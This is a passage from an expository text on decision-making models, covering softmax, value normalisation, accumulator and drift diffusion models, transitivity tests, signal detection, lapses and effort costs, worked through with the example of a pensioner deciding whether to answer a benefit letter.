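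Shevlin and colleagues found in all three experiments that people chose faster between high-value options than between middling ones, after allowing for the difference in value between the two options. Accuracy, meaning how often people picked the option with the higher rating or more points, also rose with overall value, though the trend was statistically clear only for pictures and colours. Many theorists had expected the opposite, because a dollar seems to matter less between $11 and $12 than between $1 and $2, which should make choices between valuable things harder.

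Carelessness probably doesn't explain the speed, because people tended to become more cautious when the experimenters announced that the next choices would all be between high-value options. Angelo Pirrone and Konstantinos Tsetsos objected that valuable options might increase people's motivation without making differences in value clearer to them. In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (2022), Shevlin and colleagues agreed that valuing options and deciding between them are separate processes, but defended their interpretation. The effects did not appear in a further study with gambles, perhaps because participants had to work with numbers.

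Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalysed 40 datasets, including those three experiments. The gain in speed held up, with choices about 3% faster for each standard deviation of overall value, except when the options were numbers. They found no consistent gain in accuracy. By the average estimates, if someone picks the better option 80% of the time, raising overall value by one standard deviation would leave that rate at 80% for items such as food and lower it to 76% for brightness.

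For things that people want, softmax's assumption about choices is about right on average. The plain ratio does worse, because it predicts that accuracy falls steeply as the values rise, if the difference between them stays fixed. But results varied between datasets by more than chance would produce. As values rose, accuracy clearly increased in some datasets and decreased in others, so a forecaster can't be sure that a particular choice will follow the average.

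Even between two equally good options, people chose faster when both had higher value. A model that accumulates only the difference in value cannot explain this, because the difference is zero however valuable the options are. One possible reason is that people lose more by taking time to decide when the options are good. *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards* develops this idea.

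### Value relative to the alternatives

Black type on newsprint looks black in a dim room and in bright sun, although the page reflects far more light in the sun. The eye registers how bright something is relative to its surroundings, so cells with a limited range of activity can handle an enormous range of brightness. Some neuroscientists believe that the brain treats the value of options in a similar way. In *Efficiently irrational* (2022), Glimcher argues that the resulting inconsistencies are worth accepting because representing values more precisely would take more energy.

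The most prominent version of this idea is divisive normalisation, in which the brain divides the value of each option by a quantity that grows with the values of all of them. In a simple form,

z(i) = v(i) / (σ + ω × (sum of v(j) over all options j)).

Here v(i) is the value of option i on its own, z(i) is the value that enters the choice, and σ and ω are constants. Webb, Glimcher and Louie use a more general form in *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations*, which raises the values to a power before adding them and takes the corresponding root of the sum. With σ = 0 and ω = 1, the simple form is Luce's ratio, but the ratio is now a value that people compare noisily rather than a probability.

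If claiming is worth 10 and doing nothing 8, with σ = 2 and ω = 1, both values are divided by 20, giving 0.50 and 0.40. Softmax with β = 20 then gives the woman an 88% chance of claiming. Adding 10 to both original values changes the normalised values to 0.50 and 0.45, and her chance of claiming falls to 73%. If we instead keep the original values and add a home visit worth 6, the first two normalised values become 0.38 and 0.31, and the odds of claiming by form against doing nothing fall from 7.4 to 4.7.

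Webb and colleagues found this pattern in two experiments, one varying which three options people saw and the other varying how many they saw. In the largest choice sets, people were up to 20% less likely to pick the best option. A divisive normalisation model estimated from the first experiment also predicted choices in the second better than two rival models fitted directly to the second. Divisive normalisation also implies that people choose less accurately between two good options than between two poor ones with the same difference in value, but Pirrone and colleagues found no such tendency outside judgements of brightness.

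Learned values have produced another challenge. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, compared divisive normalisation with range normalisation, which places each reward between the worst and the best in its set:

(reward − worst) / (best − worst).

In eight experiments, 500 people learned by trial and error how many points different symbols gave. Each symbol always appeared in the same set of two or three. In the main design, one set had symbols worth 14 and 50 points on average, and another had 14, 32 and 50. Dividing by the sum makes the best symbol worth 0.78 in the pair and 0.52 in the set of three, while the range formula makes it worth 1 in both. When the experimenters later offered symbols from different sets together, people liked the best symbols from the sets of three at least as much as those from the pairs,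 which fits the range formula and contradicts the divisive one.

People also undervalued a symbol worth 50 if they had learned about it alongside symbols worth 14 and 86. The range formula explains this too, because it gives that symbol a value of only 0.5. But it doesn't explain why people still preferred a symbol worth 86 to one worth 50 when each was the best in its set, or why they valued the middle symbols almost as low as the worst ones.

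Other evidence favours the divisive formula. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* reports two experiments, with 30 and 68 people, in which participants gave lower estimates for two good options when a third, inferior option was worth more. Under the range formula, the estimate for the best option would not have fallen, because that option would still have been at the top of its range.

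Some of the evidence in this dispute that people encode values relative to the alternatives may really be evidence of habit. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) proposed that people come to favour whatever they have repeatedly chosen. While learning, people repeatedly choose a symbol worth 50 when the alternatives are worth 14 and 32, but they seldom choose a symbol worth 50 when another is worth 86. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel ran nine experiments with 351 people and reanalysed six earlier datasets, two of them from Bavard and Palminteri. A model that combined ordinary learning from rewards with a tendency to repeat choices fitted better than every normalisation model they tried.

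People can also learn values on a more absolute scale when they have reason to. In *Human value learning and representation reflects rational adaptation to task demands*, Juechems, Altun and colleagues asked 46 people to advise a manufacturer on which replicas of old objects to produce. The participants learned the market prices of six objects arranged in three pairs. One group then chose only within the pairs they had seen, while the other also chose between objects from different pairs. Both groups then learned about six new objects in the same way and took a surprise test on every possible pairing.

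The group that had met mixed pairs scored about 11 percentage points higher on the surprise test. The other group tended to prefer an object worth 280, which had been the better of its pair, to objects worth 300 and 320, each the worse of its pair. A larger online version with 224 people gave similar results. Someone who expects only to accept or refuse one offer may therefore learn little more than that it is better than nothing, and be badly prepared to compare it with a different offer next year.

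### Relative thinking and the willingness to work

*A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) applies the idea of a range to each feature of the options separately. In this economic model, a person gives less weight to each pound when the amounts of money at stake range more widely, and less weight to each hour when the amounts of time range more widely. The weight falls more slowly than the range grows, so a big advantage still counts for more than a small one.

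The model predicts that an uncertain income makes people less willing to work. Suppose an evening's extra work pays £12 and the effort is as bad as losing £10. Let the weight on each feature be one divided by the square root of its range, which is one formula that meets the model's conditions.

1. If the woman's other income is certain, money ranges over £12 and effort over the equivalent of £10. The pay counts for 12/√12 = 3.5 and the effort for 10/√10 = 3.2, so she works.
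2. Now suppose a coin toss will add £4 to her other income or take £4 away. In the model this widens the range of money to £16, so the pay counts for only 12/√16 = 3.0.
3. The effort still counts for 3.2, so she stays at home.

The coin toss affects her equally whether or not she works. If utility is money minus effort, the difference between the options stays at £2, so softmax predicts no change in the probability that she works.

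Bushong and colleagues tested the model with 492 people, who imagined buying a phone. One group expected to pay between $490 and $510 and to spend 5 to 55 minutes in the shop. The other expected to pay between $190 and $810 and to spend 15 to 45 minutes. Both then learned that the phone cost $500, that half an hour had passed, and that a 15-minute survey would save them $5. In the group with the narrower price range, 58% said they would fill in the survey, compared with 44% in the other group.

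They also ran an experiment with real work, in which 570 people ranked four combinations of pay and tedious counting tasks. Everyone's list included $2.20 for 14 tasks and $2.80 for 18. When pay on the list ran from $2.20 to $2.80 and the number of tasks from 2 to 30, 46% preferred the $2.80 job to the $2.20 one. When pay ran from $0.50 to $4.50 and the number of tasks from 14 to 18, 36% did. The average pay and number of tasks were the same on both lists. Both experiments widened one range while narrowing the other, so they cannot separate the effect of money from the effect of time or work.

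Bushong and colleagues cite an experiment that is closer to the problem of a letter (Bracha, Gneezy and Loewenstein, 2015). People who had been offered $15 to complete a survey were less likely to turn up for a related one than people who had been offered $5, whether the new survey paid $5 or $15. A generous offer this year could make next year's offer less effective, though people may also have felt that the lower rate was unfair or that the higher one was no longer special.

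Economists have also proposed the reverse effect, in which a wide range of prices draws attention to price and makes it count for more. Bushong and colleagues accept that this may happen when options have many features and people overlook some of them.

### A threshold and a deadline

Softmax treats doing nothing as an option with a utility, whereas an accumulator model can treat it as what happens when time runs out. The leaky competing accumulator is one of the two models that explained Teodorescu and colleagues' results. It works as follows for a woman who can claim by form or by telephone.

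1. Each way of claiming has a running total, which starts at zero.
2. At every step, each total keeps most of its previous size, gains the value of its option plus some random noise, and loses an amount proportional to the other total.
3. A total that would fall below zero stays at zero.
4. As soon as one total reaches a threshold, she claims in that way.
5. If neither total has reached it by the deadline, she has not responded.

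A version of the model without noise shows the effect of the general level of value. At each step, each total keeps 90% of its size, loses 10% of the other total, and gains the value of its own option. The threshold is 10. If the form is worth 3 and the telephone 2, the form's total goes 3, 5.5, 7.6, 9.4, 10.9, and she claims at the fifth step. If they are worth 6 and 5, the form's total goes 6, 10.9, and she claims at the second step. With a deadline of four steps, she claims only in the second case, although the difference in value is the same.

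The two totals hardly affect each other at first, because both are small, so the early steps depend mainly on how good each option is. As the totals grow, they suppress each other more, and the difference between the options matters more. A quick decision also gives the noise less time to average out. The model can therefore produce the faster but less accurate choices that Teodorescu and colleagues saw when the difference in value between the options was held equal. In simulations by Pirrone and colleagues, a version whose thresholds fall over time made choices both faster and more accurate at higher values, so one type of model might account for the mixed results on accuracy.

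The other model that fitted was drift diffusion with noise that increases with brightness. With more noise, the running total reaches a threshold sooner, and more often reaches the wrong one.

### Responding or not responding

Psychologists study the choice between acting and not acting with go/no-go tasks, in which people press a key for some signals and hold back for others. There are two versions of the drift diffusion model for these tasks. In one, only the decision to act has a threshold, and a person who never reaches it never responds. In the other, the decision not to act also has a threshold, but an observer can't see when a person crosses it.

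Take the version with two thresholds, at a and −a, and start the total at zero. Let the drift d be u(act) − u(inaction), and let s² be the variance of the noise added in each minute. Without a deadline,

P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad/s²)).

This is softmax with β = 2a/s², so a person who waits for more evidence is more sensitive to differences in utility. The total ends at a with probability P and at −a otherwise, so its average final value is a(2P − 1). This equals the drift d multiplied by the average decision time, so the average decision time is a(2P − 1)/d.

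Suppose two women both have s² = 1. The quick one has a threshold of 1 and a drift of 0.5, and the careful one has a threshold of 2 and a drift of 0.25. With no time limit, each acts 73% of the time, but the quick woman takes 0.9 minutes on average and the careful one 3.7. In the table, they have a deadline of two minutes, after which anyone still undecided does nothing. The last row shows the careful woman after both options have improved by the same amount, assuming that this doubles the variance of the noise. Brighter patches similarly increase the noise in the second of Teodorescu and colleagues' models.

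| | Acts, no deadline | Undecided at two minutes | Acts within two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick woman | 73% | 9% | 67% |
| Careful woman | 73% | 66% | 25% |
| Careful woman, both options better | 62% | 36% | 40% |

The careful woman prefers acting, but she acts only 25% of the time because she usually reaches the deadline before deciding. An observer who fitted softmax to her behavior would wrongly conclude that she prefers doing nothing. Improving both options equally makes her choice between them closer to 50/50, but she acts more often because she decides sooner. Under softmax, the same improvement would not change how often she acts.

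With only one threshold, the careful woman would also act about 25% of the time within two minutes. Given an hour, she would act 99% of the time, compared with 73% if there is also a hidden threshold for refusing. A researcher can therefore tell the two versions apart by extending the deadline and seeing whether the response rate levels off.

### What response times add

A researcher who knows only the share of people who act can estimate ad/s² but can't tell a strong preference with a low threshold from a weak preference with a high one. If she also knows how long people take, she can separate the two, as with the quick woman and the careful one, and forecast how each would respond to a shorter deadline. Response times can also show that a model is wrong even when it fits the choices. For example, Teodorescu and colleagues could have concluded from accuracy alone that their students compared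 ratios of brightness.

These conclusions depend on the model. The two models that fitted the students' data explain differently why brighter patches sped people up. In one, the cause is larger noise, while in the other it is the early steps of the accumulation, and noise that grows with brightness plays no role. In another study, Eliana Vassena and colleagues gave people 750 milliseconds to choose between two bundles of rewards, and argued that people lower their thresholds when the bundles are close in value to avoid missing the deadline. *Phantom controllers* argues that misspecified models can create a false appearance of this kind of control.

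The most obvious measure of response time for a letter is the number of days until the form comes back, but most of those days have nothing to do with deciding. The letter may lie unopened for a week, or the woman may decide in a minute and then spend two weeks looking for her bank statements. An online form could record how long people spend on the page before they start a claim or leave, which is closer to what the models describe. It would still record no time for people who never open the page.

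## One noise parameter for every comparison

The careful woman in the last example has twice the β of the quick one because she waits for more evidence before deciding. Researchers who use softmax usually estimate one β and apply it to every comparison, easy or hard, and often to every person.

### What β stands for

In a random utility model, β measures how small the errors are. The errors include everything that affects a choice but is missing from the modeller's utilities. The woman with the benefit letter may misjudge how long the form will take, or answer the letter while distracted. Her son may deal with her post without the modeller knowing. In a model of a whole town, the errors also include differences in taste between pensioners.

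An office that finds a low β would want to know the cause, because clearer wording may reduce misjudgement but won't make people's tastes more alike. β alone doesn't show which of the two is responsible. Suppose each pensioner follows softmax with a β of 0.10 per pound a week, so the noise in her comparison has a standard deviation of £18. Suppose pensioners also differ, unmeasured, in how much they dislike claiming, with a standard deviation of £24. If these differences are independent of the noise, the variances add, and the combined standard deviation is √(18² + 24²) = £30. A softmax fitted to the whole group then has a β of about 0.06, although each pensioner's own β is still 0.10.

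Because β cannot be estimated separately from the scale of the utilities using choices alone, a difference in β between two groups is also hard to interpret. This problem arises in *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025), which reanalyses a 1995 experiment by Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether. Californian students saw six balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and guessed which cage the balls came from. Some students could win $10 for a correct guess. In the softmax model that Mu and colleagues fitted, the value of being right, R, and the size of the noise, σ, appear only as the ratio R/σ. They set R to one for everybody and estimated less noise among the students who could win money. Those students may have been less erratic, or they may have cared more about being right, and their choices fit both explanations.

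Beliefs cause a similar problem. Mu and colleagues describe two imaginary students who make nearly identical choices. One forms fairly sensible beliefs about the cage and then chooses with a lot of noise. The other's beliefs barely move from 50%, whatever balls she sees, but she chooses with so little noise that she reacts to tiny differences.

Helzner (2026) studied the problem with simulated choices in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*. After fixing the scale of utility by convention, he could recover the sensitivity parameter precisely, but his estimates of beliefs and utilities remained uncertain because an error in one could offset an error in the other.

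To learn more, a researcher needs information from outside the choices she is trying to explain. Ratings or sums of money can set the scale if she assumes that people use the ratings the same way or value the money equally. Offering people the same choice again, for example by sending a reminder, helps show how much of the noise comes from lasting differences between them.

### When one β cannot fit

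A researcher can test whether one value of β fits every comparison without knowing what β stands for. Suppose a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Under softmax, u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C), so the utility gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other gaps. With one β, a larger gap always means a higher probability of picking the option with higher utility. So she must pick A over C at least as often as she picks A over B, and at least as often as B over C. Theorists call this condition strong stochastic transitivity.

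Barbara Mellers and colleagues found a clear violation in 1992, which Rieskamp and colleagues describe. Gamble A offered a 29% chance of $3, gamble B a 5% chance of $17.50, and gamble C a 9% chance of $9.70. All three are worth about 87 cents on average. People preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time, so they should have preferred A to C at least 72% of the time, but they did so only 51% of the time.

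Softmax also predicts exactly how often people will choose A over C. Differences in utility add, so the odds multiply. The odds are 1.44 for A over B and 2.57 for B over C, so the odds for A over C are 3.7, a probability of 79%.

Rieskamp and colleagues converted these percentages from people's judgements of how strongly they preferred one gamble to another, not from counts of choices. But the result appeared both with and without real payment. A plausible explanation is that B and C have similar chances of winning, so people attend to the prizes, and $17.50 looks much better than $9.70. A and C differ clearly in both chances and prizes, which makes them harder to compare.

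Older experiments found violations in 25% of sets of three options when the options were gambles with different variances, 26% when they were gambles with cigarettes as prizes, and 46% when people said which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. Some of these violations must be due to chance, since three probabilities estimated from a limited number of choices will sometimes come out in the wrong order.

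Group averages can also violate the condition when no individual does. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, gives an extreme example, a version of Condorcet's voting paradox. A third of people rank three options i, j, k, another third rank them j, k, i, and the rest rank them k, i, j. Two thirds of the group then prefer i to j, two thirds prefer j to k, and two thirds prefer k to i, although each person's preferences are consistent.

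Differences between people are less likely to explain the results of another experiment that He and Natenzon cite. The experimenters adjusted a safe lottery and a risky one for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to choose either. The students chose a third lottery, slightly better than the safe one in every respect, over the safe one 95% of the time but over the risky one only 78% of the time. Under softmax with one β, the two figures should have been about the same.

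Jerome Busemeyer found a more striking pattern in 1985, also with real payments. People chose between a sure amount, either a loss or a gain of 1 cent, and one of two gambles. Both gambles paid nothing on average, but the outcomes had a standard deviation of 5 cents in the low-risk gamble and 50 cents in the high-risk gamble.

| Choice | Observed | Softmax with a separate β for each gamble |
|---|---|---|
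| Low-risk gamble over losing 1 cent | 75% | 73% |
| High-risk gamble over losing 1 cent | 56% | 53% |
| Low-risk gamble over gaining 1 cent | 30% | 27% |
| High-risk gamble over gaining 1 cent | 50% | 47% |

No softmax with a single β can produce the observed column, whatever the utilities.

1. Against the sure loss, the logarithm of the odds is 1.10 for the low-risk gamble and 0.24 for the high-risk one.
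2. Subtracting one from the other removes the utility of the sure loss and leaves β(u(low) − u(high)) = 0.86.
3. Against the sure gain, the logarithms are −0.85 and 0, so the same subtraction gives β(u(low) − u(high)) = −0.85.

The low-risk gamble would have to be both better and worse than the high-risk one. Busemeyer and James Townsend later explained the reversal by making the probability depend on the ratio

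(u(A) − u(B)) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noisy utilities. It is easy to see that a gamble with small stakes is better than losing a cent and worse than gaining one. With large stakes, the cent hardly registers.

The last column of the table shows how well this works if both gambles are worth nothing and β is 0.97/cent for the low-risk gamble and 0.12/cent for the high-risk one. Every forecast is about three percentage points too low, as it would be if people slightly enjoyed gambling. Fitting two numbers to four observations is a weak test, but a single β cannot even put the observations in the right order.

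If the same holds for letters, stating the exact benefit and the exact time needed would raise the response if claiming is slightly better than doing nothing and lower it if claiming is slightly worse, even if people's estimates were already right on average.

### Signal detection and the number of options

A single β can also fail when the comparison stays the same and only the number of options changes. The main evidence comes from research on memory, where the usual rival to softmax is signal detection theory. In this theory, everything a person sees or remembers produces an inner signal with random noise, which usually follows a bell curve. For example, a clerk who checks payments for fraud gets a stronger signal on average from frauds than from honest payments. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations of the noise, is called d′ (d-prime). The clerk flags a payment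 when its signal passes a cutoff. If she catches 84% of frauds and wrongly flags 16% of honest payments, her d′ is 2. A more cautious colleague who catches 50% and wrongly flags 2.3% also has a d′ of 2. The two are equally good at telling frauds from honest payments, and differ only in how strong a signal they require before flagging one.

The theory assumes that someone choosing among several items picks the one with the strongest signal. This is a random utility model with Gaussian noise instead of softmax's Gumbel noise. The two models make nearly the same predictions when there are two options, but their predictions differ more when there are more options.

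Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues (2023), in *How do people build up visual memory representations from sensory evidence?*, used this to compare them. In one experiment, 30 students saw four coloured circles for a second and then picked the colour of one of them from 2, 4, 8 or 16 colours. In another, 30 students saw five photographs of objects in quick succession and then picked the one they had seen from 2, 4 or 8 objects. The number of options should not affect how well a student remembers what they saw, so a good measure of memory should stay the same as that number changes. The table shows the average estimates.

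| Number of options | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, β | 2.42 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 3.07 |
| Colours, d′ | 1.79 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 1.84 |
| Objects, β | 1.71 | 1.96 | 2.30 | – |
| Objects, d′ | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.61 | – |

β rose steadily with the number of options, while d′ was more stable, though it crept up too in the experiment with objects. To see what this means for forecasts, take someone with the average values for two objects. Both models then say that she is right about 84% or 85% of the time. With eight objects, softmax with the same β predicts 44%, and signal detection with the same d′ predicts 53%. The average β that fits the choices among eight objects corresponds to 59%, so both forecasts are too low, but the softmax forecast misses by more.

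When Robinson and colleagues let β and d′ vary with the number of options, softmax and signal detection fitted equally well. When each model had to use one value for every number of options, signal detection fitted better in both experiments. The researchers suggest that people add or average many sensory signals, which makes the noise follow a bell curve. Gumbel noise would make more sense if people relied on the strongest signal alone.

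Another analysis of visual memory, by Klaus Oberauer in 2021, favoured softmax. Robinson and colleagues object that Oberauer judged the models by how well they fitted the data, without testing whether their parameters stayed the same when only the task changed. Stability matters more for forecasting, because a forecaster has to use a parameter estimated in one situation to predict behaviour in another. These were tests of memory, with right answers, and the results may not hold for choices between things people want. The dispute hardly matters for a letter that asks for a single action, but it would matter to an office that estimated β from such letters and then used it to forecast responses to a letter offering seven ways to claim.

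### Noise that depends on the pair

The statistician L. J. Savage illustrated the problem with strong stochastic transitivity using a child who can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child would take it over the plain bicycle every time, but still can't choose between it and the pony. Under softmax with one β, if the child chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 99% of the time, and is evenly split between the plain one and the pony, then the child must also choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony 99% of the time.

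He and Natenzon study a formula that avoids this by dividing the difference in utility by a distance between the options:

P(i over j) = F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j)).

F is an increasing function, such as the logistic curve, with F(−x) = 1 − F(x). The distance d(i, j) is small when two options are alike and easy to compare, as the bicycles are, and large when they are as different as a bicycle and a pony. With a logistic F, each pair of options in effect has its own β, equal to 1/d(i, j). Softmax is the case where every distance is one. Nested logit also fits the formula for choices between two options, with λ as the distance between options in the same nest.

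Theorists call this the moderate utility model. Beyond the obvious restrictions on the distances, it requires only that the direct distance from i to k be no longer than the distance from i to j plus the distance from j to k. As He and Natenzon proved, choices between pairs fit the model if and only if they satisfy a weaker kind of transitivity. If a person picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, then her probability of picking A over C must be greater than the smaller of those two probabilities, unless all three are equal.

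Many choices that violate the strong condition satisfy this one. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo, prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. With a logistic F, the distance for the second pair is about 2.4 times the distance for the first. The choices of female túngara frogs, which pick mates by their calls, also violate the strong condition but satisfy this one. The frogs preferred call B to call A 63% of the time, A to C 84% and B to C 69%. The strong condition requires the last figure to be at least 84%.

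The moderate utility model does not fit choices among the three gambles that Mellers and colleagues used. It requires people to choose A over C more than 59% of the time, but they did so 51% of the time. Dropping the model's restriction on distances lets it fit these choices too, but it then predicts very little about new ones. With five options, the restriction rules out more than 16 of every 17 orderings of the choice probabilities that the looser model allows.

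Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, found that the way two options are presented can change how hard they are to compare. They showed 112 people two sequences of seven numbers, one pair of numbers at a time, and paid them for identifying the sequence with the higher average. In some trials each number appeared next to one of similar size, and in others the same numbers appeared in different pairs. People were more accurate when the paired numbers were similar. If they had valued each sequence separately and then compared the values with constant noise, the pairing would not have affected their accuracy.

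In Mezzadri and Woodford's models, the person compares each pair as it appears and adds up the results. Leaving aside the extra weight that later pairs may receive, the probability of choosing the right-hand sequence is

P(right) = Φ((sum of g(right number, left number) over all pairs) / Ω).

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, g turns each comparison into a subjective difference, and Ω is the size of the noise, which can depend on how far apart the paired numbers are. Distorted differences explained the results best for some people, and changing noise did for others. Models that included both predicted choices most accurately. This suggests that people may find the same offer easier to judge if a letter puts each advantage of claiming next to the corresponding feature of not claiming, though nobody in this experiment was deciding whether to act.

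### Time to think

β can also change from one occasion to another for the same person and the same options. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, let it depend on the time t that a person has to decide:

P(i at time t) = exp(u(i)/λ(t) + α(i)) / (sum of exp(u(j)/λ(t) + α(j)) over all options j).

Here 1/λ(t) corresponds to β, and α(i) is an initial bias towards option i. With no time, λ is infinite and only the biases matter. As time grows without limit, λ falls to zero and the person picks the best option.

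The paper's example is a choice among four QR codes, each of which pays one euro per black square. At a glance, a person can only guess. With enough time, she could count the squares and take the best code, which has 248. With a little time, she might sample a few squares from each code, and would confuse codes with similar numbers of black squares more often than codes with very different numbers. Even with ten minutes to count, three research assistants returned three different sets of answers.

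Without the bias term, the model predicts that someone with no time to think responds to a letter half the time, which is absurd for a person glancing at an envelope. Suppose instead that she starts with a 2% chance of responding, and that responding is the better option. More time to think then raises her chance in the same way that a better offer did in the earlier model, where habit was a constant. So when an office's response rate rises, it cannot tell from the rate alone whether people like the offer more or have thought about it longer.

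An experimenter can test the model by setting different deadlines. Thinking changes the log odds by (u(i) − u(j))/λ(t), whatever the initial bias. So if ten seconds of thought raise the log odds twice as much for one offer as for another, a minute of thought must also raise them twice as much.

### Lapses

In softmax, mistakes become extremely rare as the difference in utility grows. A lapse is a mistake of another kind, which is just as likely when the choice is easy. With two options and a lapse rate of ε, the usual formula is

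P(act) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−βd)) + ε/2, where d = u(act) − u(inaction).

Ignoring lapses distorts the estimate of β. A person with β = 2 who lapses 10% of the time acts 71% of the time when acting is better by 0.5, and a researcher who ignores lapses would infer a β of 1.8. When acting is better by 3, she acts 95% of the time, and the same researcher would infer a β of 1.0.

The formula treats a lapse as a coin toss. That is reasonable for a participant who presses one of two keys, but hardly for someone who receives a letter. With ε = 0.04, at least 2% of people would respond to any letter, however bad the offer, yet distraction doesn't make people fill in long forms. For letters, a lapse should usually count as doing nothing. Lapses then set an upper limit on the response rate, as in the earlier model in which people ignore letters out of habit.

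Researchers can also add a term for repetition. If b measures the pull of the previous choice, βd becomes βd + b for someone who acted last time and βd − b for someone who did not. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates sensitivity, repetition and lapses separately, along with how much the decision maker cares about money, equality and the environment. It fixes the total weight on those three goals at one because that total could not otherwise be distinguished from β. The joint model predicted new choices better than simpler versions did. The subjects were language models playing economic games, so the study tests an estimation method but doesn't show how people choose.

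### People who would never act

Softmax gives everyone some chance of acting. If every recipient has a 2% chance of responding to each letter, independently of what she did before, 87% will have responded at least once after 100 letters. The office sending the letters might reasonably suspect that many people would never respond.

Luce's rule has trouble with people who choose inconsistently in some comparisons but not in others. *General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) describes Alice, who usually, but not always, chooses wine over beer and beer over soda. She always chooses wine over soda. Luce's rule can represent that "always" only by giving soda a weight of zero, but then she would never choose soda over beer.

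In their threshold Luce model, a person first rules out every option that is far worse than the best one available, and then applies the Luce rule to the rest. An option with weight v(i) survives if

(1 + α) × v(i) ≥ v(j) for every option j in the choice set.

Here α is a fixed number, zero or more, and is unrelated to the bias in the previous model. Suppose 1 + α is 4, and wine, beer and soda have weights of 9, 3 and 1. Wine is three times as good as beer and beer is three times as good as soda, so Alice picks the better drink 75% of the time in either pair. Wine is nine times as good as soda, which is over the threshold of 4, so she never picks soda when wine is available.

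The threshold changes what a low response rate means. With 1 + α = 4, a woman responds either never or at least 20% of the time, because she has a chance of responding only if the weight of doing nothing is at most four times that of responding. If 2% of a group respond, at most 10% can have any chance of responding, and the rest will ignore every further letter of the same kind. A small improvement to the offer would have no effect on someone well below the threshold, but would raise the chance of someone just below it from zero to at least 20%.

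It is hard to show that a probability is exactly zero. Someone who ignores 100 letters in a row could still have a 2% or 3% chance of responding to the next. The threshold model is most useful when a forecast depends on reaching people who have not responded before. An office can compare it with softmax by measuring how quickly the response rate falls over repeated reminders.

### The case for simplicity

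Each of these models adds something to estimate, and a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the data that will not recur. Rieskamp and colleagues warn that such a model may describe old choices better than a simple one but predict new choices worse. Softmax has also outperformed some of its rivals outright.

The bingo experiment is a good example. Two thirds of the balls in cage A bore the letter N, compared with half of those in cage B. The students knew this, and they knew whether the chance that the experimenter had used cage A was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. El-Gamal and Grether had proposed that students pick A when the number of N balls exceeds some cutoff, except that they sometimes guess at random. This is a model of pure lapses, with no softmax noise. Mu and colleagues fitted it to the choices of 221 of the students, along with several others. In their softmax model, a student who believes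 that the balls came from cage A with probability q picks A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2q − 1)/σ)).

The table compares the models by the Akaike information criterion, a score that rises as fit worsens and as parameters are added, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff with random guessing | 4 | 3912 |
| Probit (bell-curve noise in the beliefs) | 3 | 3700 |
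| Softmax with correct beliefs | 1 | 3604 |
| Softmax with estimated beliefs | 4 | 3554 |
| Neural network | 5 | 3554 |

Softmax with only a noise parameter did better than the cutoff and probit models, which have three or four parameters. The full softmax model did as well as the neural network while using one parameter fewer. In the cutoff model, students guess equally often however strong the evidence is. It failed because students made fewer mistakes when the evidence was strong.

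The probit model failed for the opposite reason. It predicts almost no mistakes when the evidence is overwhelming, but the students still made some. Softmax allows for these mistakes because a belief can't exceed 100%. At the estimated σ of 0.38, it predicts that even a student who is certain of cage A will pick the other cage 7% of the time. This works much like a lapse rate, so part of softmax's success comes from the limited range of its utilities rather than from the logistic curve.

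The experiment was also an easy test for a single β. The students made the same kind of decision for the same reward in every trial, so comparisons did not vary in the way that made softmax fail in the experiments with gambles and rectangles. Comparisons may also vary little for an office that sends similar letters to similar people every year. But one β was not enough for all the students. When Mu and colleagues allowed for several types of student, each with its own noise and its own way of forming beliefs, a model with three types scored better than models with one or two.

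## The effort of acting

Filling in a benefit form is work. The simplest way to allow for this in softmax is to subtract an effort cost from the utility of claiming, as one would subtract a fee. If the benefit is worth R, the work costs C and doing nothing is worth zero, then

P(claim) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R − C))).

If the woman with the letter minds an hour of paperwork as much as losing £10, the hour affects her choice as a £10 charge would. Researchers can't look up C as they could a charge, so they estimate it by offering people small rewards for squeezing a handle or doing mental exercises, and varying the reward and the work separately.

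### How value falls as effort rises

Chong, Apps and colleagues (2017), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs*, fitted four formulas to choices of this kind. Each formula gives the subjective value of an offer, which is what the offer is worth to the person after allowing for the effort. R is the reward, E is the effort as a share of the hardest level, and k measures how much the person minds effort. Chong and colleagues then put the subjective value into softmax. The alternative to the offer was always one credit for the easiest version of the task.

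Suppose an offer pays 4 credits. To compare the four formulas, we can set β to 1 and choose k in each so that the offer is worth 1 credit at full effort. All four then predict that people accept half the time at full effort, but their predictions differ for easier versions of the task.

| Function | Subjective value | Value at E = 0.2 | Value at E = 0.8 | Accepted at E = 0.2 | Accepted at E = 0.8 |
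|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R(1 − kE) | 3.4 | 1.6 | 92% | 65% |
| Parabolic | R − kE² | 3.9 | 2.1 | 95% | 75% |
| Hyperbolic | R / (1 + kE) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 82% | 54% |
| Exponential | R × exp(−kE) | 3.0 | 1.3 | 88% | 58% |

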